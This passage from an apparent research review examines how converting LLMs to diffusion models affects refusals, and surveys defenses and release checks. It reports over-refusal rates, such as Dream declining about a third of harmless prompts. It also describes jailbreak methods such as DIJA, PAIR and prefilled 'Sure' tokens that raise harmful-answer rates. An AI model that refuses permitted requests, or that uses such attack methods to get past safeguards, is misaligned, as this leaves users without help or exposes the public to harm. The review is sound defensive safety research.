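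Jeung and colleagues found a similar pattern with longer prompts. Of the 70 longest prompts in a set of harmless requests that look harmful, LLaDA answered 39, LLaDA-1.5 answered 32, and Dream answered 10.

Dream still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, since it answered about two thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. But part of its low harmful-response rate probably comes from a general tendency to refuse. On a test with only harmful requests, Dream would look like the safest of the four models in the table, though it may also be the least useful to someone asking about a sensitive but legitimate subject.

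These tests of over-refusal included no Qwen model, so they cannot show where Dream's tendency to refuse came from. The most likely source is instruction tuning. Running XSTest on Dream-Base and Dream-Instruct would help test this, because the tuning is the main difference between them.

### Comparing scores from different papers

Papers that propose defenses for diffusion models usually also test the models without the defense. The table combines those undefended results with the results from Dumitrescu and colleagues. It excludes adversarial prompts.

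| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (Dumitrescu and colleagues) | Harmful answers, HarmBench (Jeung and colleagues) | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest (Lee and colleagues) | Long harmless prompts answered (Jeung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | – | – | – |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 7.0% | – | – | – |
| Dream-Instruct | 1.9% | 0.2% | 32.9% | 14.3% |
| LLaDA | 2.6% | 14.6% | 11.5% | 55.7% |
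| LLaDA-1.5 | – | 12.7% | 12.0% | 45.7% |

The table is most complete for Dream and LLaDA, which are the least useful for studying whether safety alignment survives conversion. It has only one measurement each for Fast-dLLM v2 and the autoregressive model it was converted from.

Comparing models across columns to fill the gaps would be misleading. LLaDA's harmful-response rate on plain requests was 14.6% in the study by Jeung and colleagues and 2.6% in the one by Dumitrescu and colleagues. The second rate is about a third of the rate Dumitrescu and colleagues measured for Qwen, but comparing the first with that same Qwen rate would make the diffusion model seem to give harmful answers almost twice as often.

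The two studies used different requests, which may explain much of the gap. Answer length may also contribute. Jeung and colleagues generated 512 tokens per answer. They chose that length as a demanding test because it consistently produced high harmful-response rates. Their figures are consistent with 160 requests run three times, in which case Dream gave one harmful answer in 480 attempts and LLaDA gave 70.

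Test settings also change how capable these models appear, and not always in the same direction. Dream scored 51.8% on GSM8K in the study by Dumitrescu and colleagues but 33.9% in the one by Lee and colleagues, who limited answers to 128 tokens. LLaDA scored 73.2% in the first study and 82.5% in the second. Judging a conversion from one configuration is therefore risky, because that configuration can favor one diffusion model over another.

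The choice of judge can matter even more. Lee and colleagues scored every answer with both Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model given StrongREJECT's judging instructions. In one adversarial test based on StrongREJECT, Llama Guard 4 labeled 80.0% of Dream's answers harmful, while gpt-oss labeled only 4.9% harmful. For LLaDA in the same test, the two rates were nearly equal, at 89.1% and 88.9%. Lee and colleagues report the average of the two judges' rates, which for Dream is 42.5%, far from either judge's rate.

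The judges probably differ because they apply different standards. Llama Guard 4 checks for unsafe content, while under StrongREJECT's instructions, the judge rates how useful the answer would be. An answer that mentions harmful material but gives the user little help could be labeled harmful under the first standard but not the second. Llama Guard 4 is not always stricter, since in another adversarial test it labeled 15.0% of Dream's answers harmful while gpt-oss labeled 26.0%.

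Judges probably disagree less about plain requests, where most responses are clear refusals. Still, the three-answer difference between Qwen and Fast-dLLM v2 could easily change with another judge.

### DiffusionGemma's safety and ability scores

A comparison between DiffusionGemma and its source model, Gemma 4, would be especially useful because Gemma 4 had full post-training and the conversion was probably much longer than that of Fast-dLLM v2. In the model card, Google reports that DiffusionGemma had few policy violations and few unjustified refusals. But Google's comparison is with the previous generation's Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, and it reports that DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 models are both much safer than those. The card contains no violation or refusal rates for DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4.

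Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma could have reduced safety even if DiffusionGemma is much safer than Gemma 3. In an invented example, Gemma 3 violates the policies on 10% of test prompts, Gemma 4 on 1% and DiffusionGemma on 3%. The conversion would then have tripled the violation rate, though it would still be well below Gemma 3's.

Some of the card's wording may also come from the Gemma 4 documentation, because the card describes minimal violations "across all model sizes" but covers only one model, with 25.2 billion parameters. The statement may still be true of DiffusionGemma, but it is too general to measure what the conversion changed.

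In the main text of the technical report, Google DeepMind gives scores on 20 benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge, image understanding, instruction following and multi-step tasks, but none of them tests refusal or harmful content. The list of known limitations covers lower ability, short answers, repeated words, formatting errors with images and speed under heavy load, but not safety.

The ability scores, by contrast, are properly paired. The table gives a selection, all with reasoning turned on.

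| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service tasks) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 73.8 | 63.3 | 54.3 |

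The losses vary widely by benchmark. DiffusionGemma kept nearly all of Gemma 4's ability to follow explicit instructions but lost 17 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored slightly higher than Gemma 4 when neither used tools (11.0% against 8.7%) but lower when both used search (11.9% against 17.2%).

The cause of the drop also seems to vary by benchmark. DiffusionGemma loses 5 points on MMLU Pro, and 3.8 of them are still missing when it generates autoregressively, one token at a time, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from changes in the weights. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it loses 17.2 points but recovers 11.5 of them with autoregressive generation, which suggests that this loss comes mainly from the way the model generates its answers.

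The ability scores don't show how well refusals survive conversion. Refusing an obviously harmful request might be like following a simple instruction, an ability that barely declined. Judging whether an ambiguous request is harmful might depend more on reasoning, which declined a great deal.

A formatting fault can look like a loss of ability. Google DeepMind found that when DiffusionGemma is given images, it sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning, even when the reasoning is correct. With reasoning turned off, its MMMU Pro score rises from 54.3 to 66.0. A similar fault could distort a safety test with images. If a model reasoned about a harmful request and then refused without marking where its reasoning ended, a judge might treat the reasoning as part of the answer.

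### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Conversion could also change how often a model states falsehoods, insults people or treats groups unequally. Lee and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores of 55.4% for Dream, 55.6% for LLaDA and 56.4% for LLaDA-1.5. They did not run a Qwen model under the same conditions, so Dream's score does not show whether conversion made it more or less truthful.

A higher TruthfulQA score may partly reflect caution. When Lee and colleagues added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, LLaDA's score rose from 55.6% to 63.7%, but its refusal rate on the same questions rose from 2.5% to 58.7%. Dream's score rose from 55.4% to 59.8%, and its refusal rate rose from 18.3% to 30.8%. The instruction may have made the models more careful about facts, or the scoring may favor models that avoid an answer. A study of conversion should report refusals alongside truthfulness,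 because a converted model that had only become more cautious might otherwise appear more honest.

Google says that DiffusionGemma went through evaluations intended to reduce bias, but the model card gives no bias scores for DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4.

Toxic replies to ordinary questions are harder to study than refusals because a well-tuned source model rarely produces them. If conversion raised their rate from 0.5% to 1%, a researcher using separate prompts for each model would need about 4,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. StrongREJECT's 313 requests are too few to detect that change, and they test how a model responds to harmful requests rather than ordinary questions.

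### Whether diffusion decoding suppresses harmful output

All three diffusion models that Dumitrescu and colleagues tested had lower harmful-response rates than Qwen. This might suggest that generating text by diffusion suppresses some harmful output, whatever the model has learned. The idea is plausible because bidirectional attention lets a word such as "sorry" influence the whole answer, including the words before it, although a word such as "sure" could push the answer towards compliance in the same way.

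The rates themselves are weak support. Dream and LLaDA differ from Qwen in their weights and tuning as well as in how they generate text. Fast-dLLM v2 is the closest match to Qwen, and its rate was only 1 point lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also generates its blocks from left to right, so it might show only part of any effect that comes from filling in a whole answer at once.

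A better test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the decoding. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this with LLaDA, comparing the usual rule, which keeps the most confident predictions, with one that chooses at random. On a set of adversarial requests, the harmful-response rate was about 10 percentage points higher under the usual rule.

Li and colleagues attribute this to competition between refusal and compliance words. Partway through the network's layers, both could have high probabilities at different positions in the same answer. If the compliance word has slightly higher confidence, the sampler keeps it and discards the refusal word, and every later step builds on that choice. Random selection makes the refusal word more likely to be kept.

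Forcing the first word of the answer to be "Sorry" reduced the harmful-response rate most when done in the earliest steps. Doing it then reduced the rate by about 23 points more than doing it midway.

These results suggest that standard decoding makes LLaDA more likely to produce harmful output, at least for adversarial requests. But random selection also raised the perplexity of the text, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from answers too poor to count as harmful. LLaDA also refused openly harmful requests effectively with standard decoding, so the decoding method can make less difference for those requests.

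Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the models filled in their answers. The table gives harmful-response rates on two sets of adversarial prompts.

| Model and prompt set | Left to right | Most confident first | Right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, set A | 71.3% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| LLaDA, set B | 51.9% | 56.3% | 54.4% |
| Dream, set A | 19.4% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Dream, set B | 49.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% |

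Dream produced fewer harmful answers when it filled in its most confident predictions first than when it wrote from left to right, as the idea of suppression would predict. LLaDA produced slightly more with the confidence-first order. The rates are consistent with 160 prompts in each test, which is few enough that most of these differences could be chance. Left-to-right generation in this experiment also differs from autoregressive generation, because the model still attends to the masks that follow and uses weights trained for diffusion.

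Jeung and colleagues found that Dream mostly produced end-of-text tokens when generating from right to left, so its apparently near-perfect safety in that setting reflects a failure to write. They suspect that the weights Dream inherited from Qwen2.5 favor writing forwards and make backward generation unstable.

Broken text also makes it hard to interpret the increase in Dream's harmful-response rate under DiffuGuard, the defense that Li and colleagues built partly on random selection. In the same adversarial tests, based on JailbreakBench, Lee and colleagues counted answers as broken if they were empty, repeated a token more than three times or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. With DiffuGuard, 89% to 97% of Dream's answers were broken, compared with at most 7% without it. Because the judges were scoring mostly broken text, the increase provides little evidence about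 whether random selection makes a working converted model more likely to help with harmful requests.

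## Keeping or restoring refusal when converting a model

Dream-Instruct learned nearly all of its refusals after the conversion. When Wang and colleagues gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests to Dream-Base, which has had no instruction tuning, it answered 208 of them (66.5%) harmfully. Dream-Instruct answered 6 harmfully. A developer can therefore convert a base checkpoint and teach it to refuse afterwards. One who starts from a safety-tuned model can instead try to protect its refusals during the conversion and repair any damage later.

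### Choosing the source checkpoint

Starting from a base checkpoint makes sense for a developer with good safety data. But later instruction tuning can make the model refuse harmless requests, as it probably did with Dream.

The Dream-Base result might also reflect a loss of refusal during conversion. In another study, a Qwen base checkpoint refused nearly all harmful requests. If Dream's source, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved similarly, the conversion removed most of its refusals. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly, but running StrongREJECT on Qwen2.5-7B would test this.

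An instruction-tuned checkpoint is the better starting point for a developer without much safety data. It already refuses harmful requests, its refusal rate gives a baseline for judging the conversion, and it can generate training answers. These advantages shrink if the conversion is so long that the developer has to repeat the instruction tuning. A low learning rate may help preserve refusal. Ye and colleagues found that it helped preserve general language knowledge, but they did not measure refusals.

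### Putting refusals in the conversion data

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals into the conversion data. The best evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary fine-tuning of autoregressive models. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned two chat models on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Its safety score averages measures of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

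| Training method | Llama 2 safety | Llama 2 score on the three subjects | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 |
| The same, with 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 |

In both models, mixing in safety data prevented less than half of the drop in score. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33 points. Llama 2's score fell by 48, so it must also have become less truthful or more biased, which refusal examples might not prevent.

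The data also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. When Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Dream on refusals alone, it gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but its average on two mathematics and science tests fell from 57.2 to 46.9. It also answered only 3 of the 70 long harmless prompts, down from 10.

Leaving refusals out of the fine-tuning data is also risky. Dream lost much of its safety when Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned it only on safe, helpful answers. They describe their dataset as having 30,000 examples, but their training details list 3,021, of which 1,288 belong to the safe part. If the smaller count is right, about 1,300 examples were enough to cause this loss.

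A developer can use the source model's own answers as training targets, as Ma and colleagues did, instead of writing refusals. To preserve refusals, the developer would add harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, to the prompts. The answers would then show which of these requests the source model refuses and how it words its refusals. They would also include its mistakes, so the developer should remove any harmful answers before training.

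### Limiting changes with adapters

BYOD protects the original model by freezing its weights, but users of the converted model also get the adapters. Kuiper and Bagheri tested the converted model only for ability.

The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that adapters alone offer little protection. They used adapters with a rank of 16, compared with 1,024 in BYOD, and ordinary training with these adapters still cut the safety score by more than half.

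SafeAnchor adds constraints to the adapters. It starts with 500 prompts paired with good responses, including refusals, and finds the directions in the adapter weights that most affect the probability of those responses. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions and $g$ is the update that the new task calls for, the constrained update is

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

This removes the part of the update that would change the model along the safety directions, although SafeAnchor lets some of it through in layers that matter less for safety. A second loss penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the 500 prompts. After each subject, the method measures the refusal rate on 200 other requests and briefly retrains the model if the rate has fallen below 95% of its original value.

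Guo and colleagues tested constrained weight updates only on models that stayed autoregressive. Conversion also opens the attention mask so that tokens can attend to later ones. This changes the model's internal states before any weights are updated, so constraining the updates would not prevent it.

### Representation alignment

The method in *Don't Retrain, Align* (May 2026) acts on the internal states directly. It uses two copies of the source model. The teacher stays frozen and keeps causal attention, while the student has bidirectional attention and becomes the converted model. Each training step works as follows:

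1. Choose a random masking rate and mask that share of a training text.
2. Give the masked text to the student, which predicts the missing tokens using the source model's label shift.
3. Give the complete text to the teacher and record its internal state at every layer and position.
4. Compare these states with the student's.
5. Update the student to predict the missing tokens better and to bring its states closer to the teacher's.

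For a text of $L$ tokens and a network of $K$ layers, let $h^{(\ell)}_i$ be the student's state at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $g^{(\ell)}_i$ the teacher's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KL}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_i,\,g^{(\ell)}_i\big)\Big)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ leaves out the $1/t$ weight, and every run includes another loss from earlier research on diffusion training.

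The weight $\lambda$ considerably affects performance. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 22.6% of HumanEval problems in at least one of ten attempts at $\lambda=1$, 31.0% at $\lambda=10$ and 29.3% at $\lambda=20$, compared with 24.9% without alignment. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, alignment raised the share from 31.1% to 40.5%. Freezing the word embeddings and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, roughly doubled the training speed and slightly improved the result.

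A 4-billion-parameter version beat Dream when each had ten attempts (61.6% against 59.2%) but did much worse with one attempt (30.5% against 56.7%). Reliability on a single attempt matters more for refusals, because someone making a harmful request needs only one harmful answer.

*Don't Retrain, Align* reports only coding benchmarks, so whether alignment preserves refusals is still a guess. There is reason to expect it would, because with the label shift, both models predict the first word of the answer from their state at the last token of the prompt. If the student's state there matches the teacher's, the student should also begin with a refusal when the teacher does.

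But the training text was code, so the method had little chance to compare the two models' states on harmful requests. A close match on code may not carry over to those requests. A developer could add harmful requests to the training text. The teacher would supply the target states even if the text contained no refusals.

A model could also lose its ability to refuse while average similarity stays high. Earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal states controls refusal. If that direction accounted for 2% of a state's squared length, removing it entirely would still leave a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.98}\approx 0.99$ with the original state. A developer who uses alignment should therefore measure refusals directly.

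### Changing the target after conversion

Ordinary safety tuning of a diffusion model masks parts of a refusal, so the visible words of the answer all come from that refusal. The model is therefore not trained to stop once "Sure" or part of a harmful answer is already in place. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) inserted one token of a harmful answer into LLaDA's first step, and the harmful-response rate rose from 2% to 17%.

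A2D, a method by Jeung and colleagues, trains the model on harmful answers but changes the prediction targets. Suppose a harmful answer begins "Sure, first buy the parts", and the masks hide "first" and "the". Ordinary training would teach the model to restore those words, but A2D teaches it to predict the end-of-text token in both places. Because the masking rate varies, the model learns to do this with almost any amount of the harmful answer visible. The targets for safe answers stay the same.

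The table shows how A2D and three other kinds of training affected Dream. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewriting the request. The DIJA attack gives Dream a partly written harmful answer with gaps to fill. The mathematics and science score is the average described above.

| Further training | Harmful, plain requests | Harmful, PAIR | Harmful, DIJA | Mathematics and science | Long harmless prompts answered |
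|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 11.0% | 84.4% | 57.2 | 10 of 70 |
| Refusals only | 0.0% | 31.9% | 85.4% | 46.9 | 3 of 70 |
| Safe, helpful answers only | 31.5% | 75.4% | 89.4% | 50.3 | – |
| Preference pairs | 0.0% | 4.0% | 68.1% | 56.2 | 9 of 70 |
| A2D | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 55.9 | 9 of 70 |

A2D's largest advantage over preference training is against DIJA. It also did better against ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside another task (a 9.4% attack success rate, compared with 28.5% for preference training), but about the same against PAIR. On plain requests, Dream had almost no room to improve. A2D uses about a third as much computation per training step as preference training, and it reduced Dream's abilities only a little.

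The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Jeung and colleagues report that models trained with A2D refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues found that Dream refused about a third of them without A2D, and after A2D it still failed to answer 61 of the 70 long harmless prompts. Perhaps the safe examples stopped Dream from refusing short harmless prompts but not long ones, or the studies counted refusals differently. A model trained with A2D can refuse by returning an empty answer, which a judge looking for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss.

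Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, train the model to place a refusal in the middle of the answer, between the 20th and 60th tokens. The refusal ends with an end-of-text token, so even if an attacker controls the opening words, the answer should soon stop. For a safe sentence $s^+$ and a harmful one $s^-$, the reward is

$$R=\max_k \log p(s^+\text{ starting at }k)-\max_k \log p(s^-\text{ starting at }k)$$

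where $k$ ranges over the positions in that window. A penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. Training LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two A100 processors. Against most of eight attacks, the harmful-response rate fell from between 64% and 80% to below 10%. Scores fell slightly on GSM8K (69.8 to 68.3), MMLU (66.4 to 65.9) and HumanEval (32.8 to 30.4). None of these tests measures over-refusal.

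Xie and colleagues chose to train the middle tokens of the answer because harmful phrases did more damage there than at the start. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues used different phrases at each position, such as "Sure, here is" at the start and "The next step is" in the middle. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase throughout, which isolates the effect of position. On Dream-Instruct, that phrase led to harmful answers to 74.1% of requests when placed at the start of the answer, 20.5% a quarter of the way through and 5.1% halfway. Middle-token training may therefore suit Dream less well than LLaDA. Xie and colleagues did not train Dream, though they found that it also tends to write from left to right.

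Yamabe and Sakuma use reinforcement learning to teach recovery. They take a harmful answer $r$ to a request $q$, keep some of its tokens, mask the rest and let the model finish. A separate model then scores the finished answer $\hat r$ for safety and usefulness, and training maximizes the average score:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,\hat r)\big],\qquad \hat r\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\, r_t)$$

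Here $r_t$ is the harmful answer with only the tokens kept at step $t$ visible. As training goes on, more tokens stay visible, so the task gets harder.

Recovery training cut LLaDA's harmful-response rate from 44.0% to 1.3% with four of 128 harmful tokens in place. The same training from fully masked answers cut it only to 22.0%. With 32 tokens in place, the rate after recovery training was still 50.7%. LLaDA's average over eleven ability benchmarks hardly changed (52.2 to 52.6), but its HumanEval score fell from 22.0 to 17.1. The benchmarks do not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Yamabe and Sakuma did not test Dream.

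In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method that changes how the model generates its answer without changing its weights. They found that a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 96% of Dream's unsafe answers, but the sampler fixed one in place in only 2%. Their new sampler checks the first eight positions during the first eight steps. If refusal words remain likely enough for three steps in a row, and more likely than words such as "Sure", it fixes the most likely refusal word in place.

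On HarmBench, this roughly halved Dream's harmful-response rate, from 10.0% to 5.3%. GSM8K scores barely changed (29.3 to 29.1), but the only other ability test was sorting news articles by topic, so the results do not show whether Dream's over-refusal got worse. The method is easy to try before more training when a converted model still predicts refusal words but fails to keep them, though it would do little for a model that no longer predicts them.

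### Does retraining make retention irrelevant?

For plain harmful requests, there is largely no need to preserve the old refusals, because a developer can teach refusal again in a few thousand training steps. Yamabe and Sakuma applied their training to MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images that gave harmful answers to 79.7% of harmful requests. After 2,500 steps, the rate fell to 3.3%. Even a simpler version of the training, which starts from fully masked answers, reduced it to 2.0%.

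Training on new examples is much less reliable for requests unlike those in the training data. Xie and colleagues found their method weaker against attacks that hide the request in a story or metaphor, and they suspect that their training data had too few such prompts. Fine-tuning Dream on refusals alone removed its last harmful answers to plain requests but raised its rate of harmful answers under the PAIR attack from 11.0% to 31.9%, an increase that tests using only plain requests would have missed.

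Safety training can also teach a model more than refusal. A source model might answer a question about medicine doses but add a warning, or respond gently to someone who mentions self-harm. A developer can write new examples of such behavior only after noticing that the source model has it, and documentation may not reveal it. Jeung and colleagues had to apply A2D on top of the existing safety tuning in Dream and LLaDA because the models' developers had not published how they did that tuning.

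How much retaining safety behavior matters therefore depends on who converts the model. Google DeepMind has Gemma 4's original training data and could teach most of the model's safety behavior again, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have that data. Training on the source model's answers would help, because it can copy undocumented behavior, but only for the kinds of prompts the developer thinks to include.

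### An acceptance check before release

Before releasing a converted model, a developer should compare its refusals with those of the source model on the same prompts, using the sampler settings that users will get. The developer should set the largest acceptable drop in refusals before seeing the results.

SafeAnchor's threshold is a useful starting point, but applying it to a single measured rate would be too lenient. In the invented example from the measurement section, the refusal rate fell from 92% to 88% on 400 prompts. The threshold would be 95% of 92%, or 87.4%, so the converted model would pass. But the confidence interval for the fall was about 1 to 7 points, so the true refusal rate could be as low as 85%, which is below the threshold.

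SafeAnchor uses 200 prompts. With that number, a model whose refusal rate had really fallen by 7 points would pass about one time in seven, assuming the two models differ on 10% of prompts. A stricter rule would allow release only if the whole confidence interval stays within the limit. Under that rule and the same assumption, a converted model whose refusal rate had not changed would need about 370 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

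The table shows this kind of check for Fast-dLLM v2 and its source, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using results from Dumitrescu and colleagues. The limits of 3 and 5 points are suggestions.

| What to compare | What should stop the release | Fast-dLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | the interval includes a rise of more than 3 points | 7.0%, against 8.0% for the source; the unpaired interval reaches 3.1 points worse, so the check needs results for each prompt |
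| Requests that only the source model refused | any useful help with the most dangerous requests | at most 22 flagged answers to read |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes | the interval includes a rise of more than 5 points | still to measure |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | a clear rise | 93% for both models, too high to reveal much further loss |
| Empty or broken answers | a higher rate on harmful prompts than on harmless ones | still to measure |

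Fast-dLLM v2 should not pass yet on these figures, though nothing suggests that the conversion made it less safe. The developer also needs an absolute safety limit, because a converted model that is as unsafe as its source would pass every comparison between the two.

A developer who plans to add new safety training should run the check both before and after that training. The first run shows what the conversion damaged. If the developer tests only the finished model, new refusals of common harmful requests could hide the loss of refusals for less common requests.

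A model can also pass a safety test because it no longer writes coherently. When Yamabe and Sakuma left too much of the harmful answer visible during training, the model learned to get good scores by producing meaningless text.

The judge can also miss harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 labeled 8% of LLaDA's answers under the DIJA attack as harmful, while two people who read the same answers labeled 14% and 12% as harmful.

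A failed attack may also reflect how the researchers ran it more than how the model behaves. The ReNeLLM attack produced harmful answers from the standard LLaDA model 0.3% of the time for Wang and colleagues, 56.5% for Jeung and colleagues and 92.7% for Yamabe and Sakuma. The three groups used different requests and judges, but the gap is so large that a low rate under attack is reassuring only if the same set-up succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.
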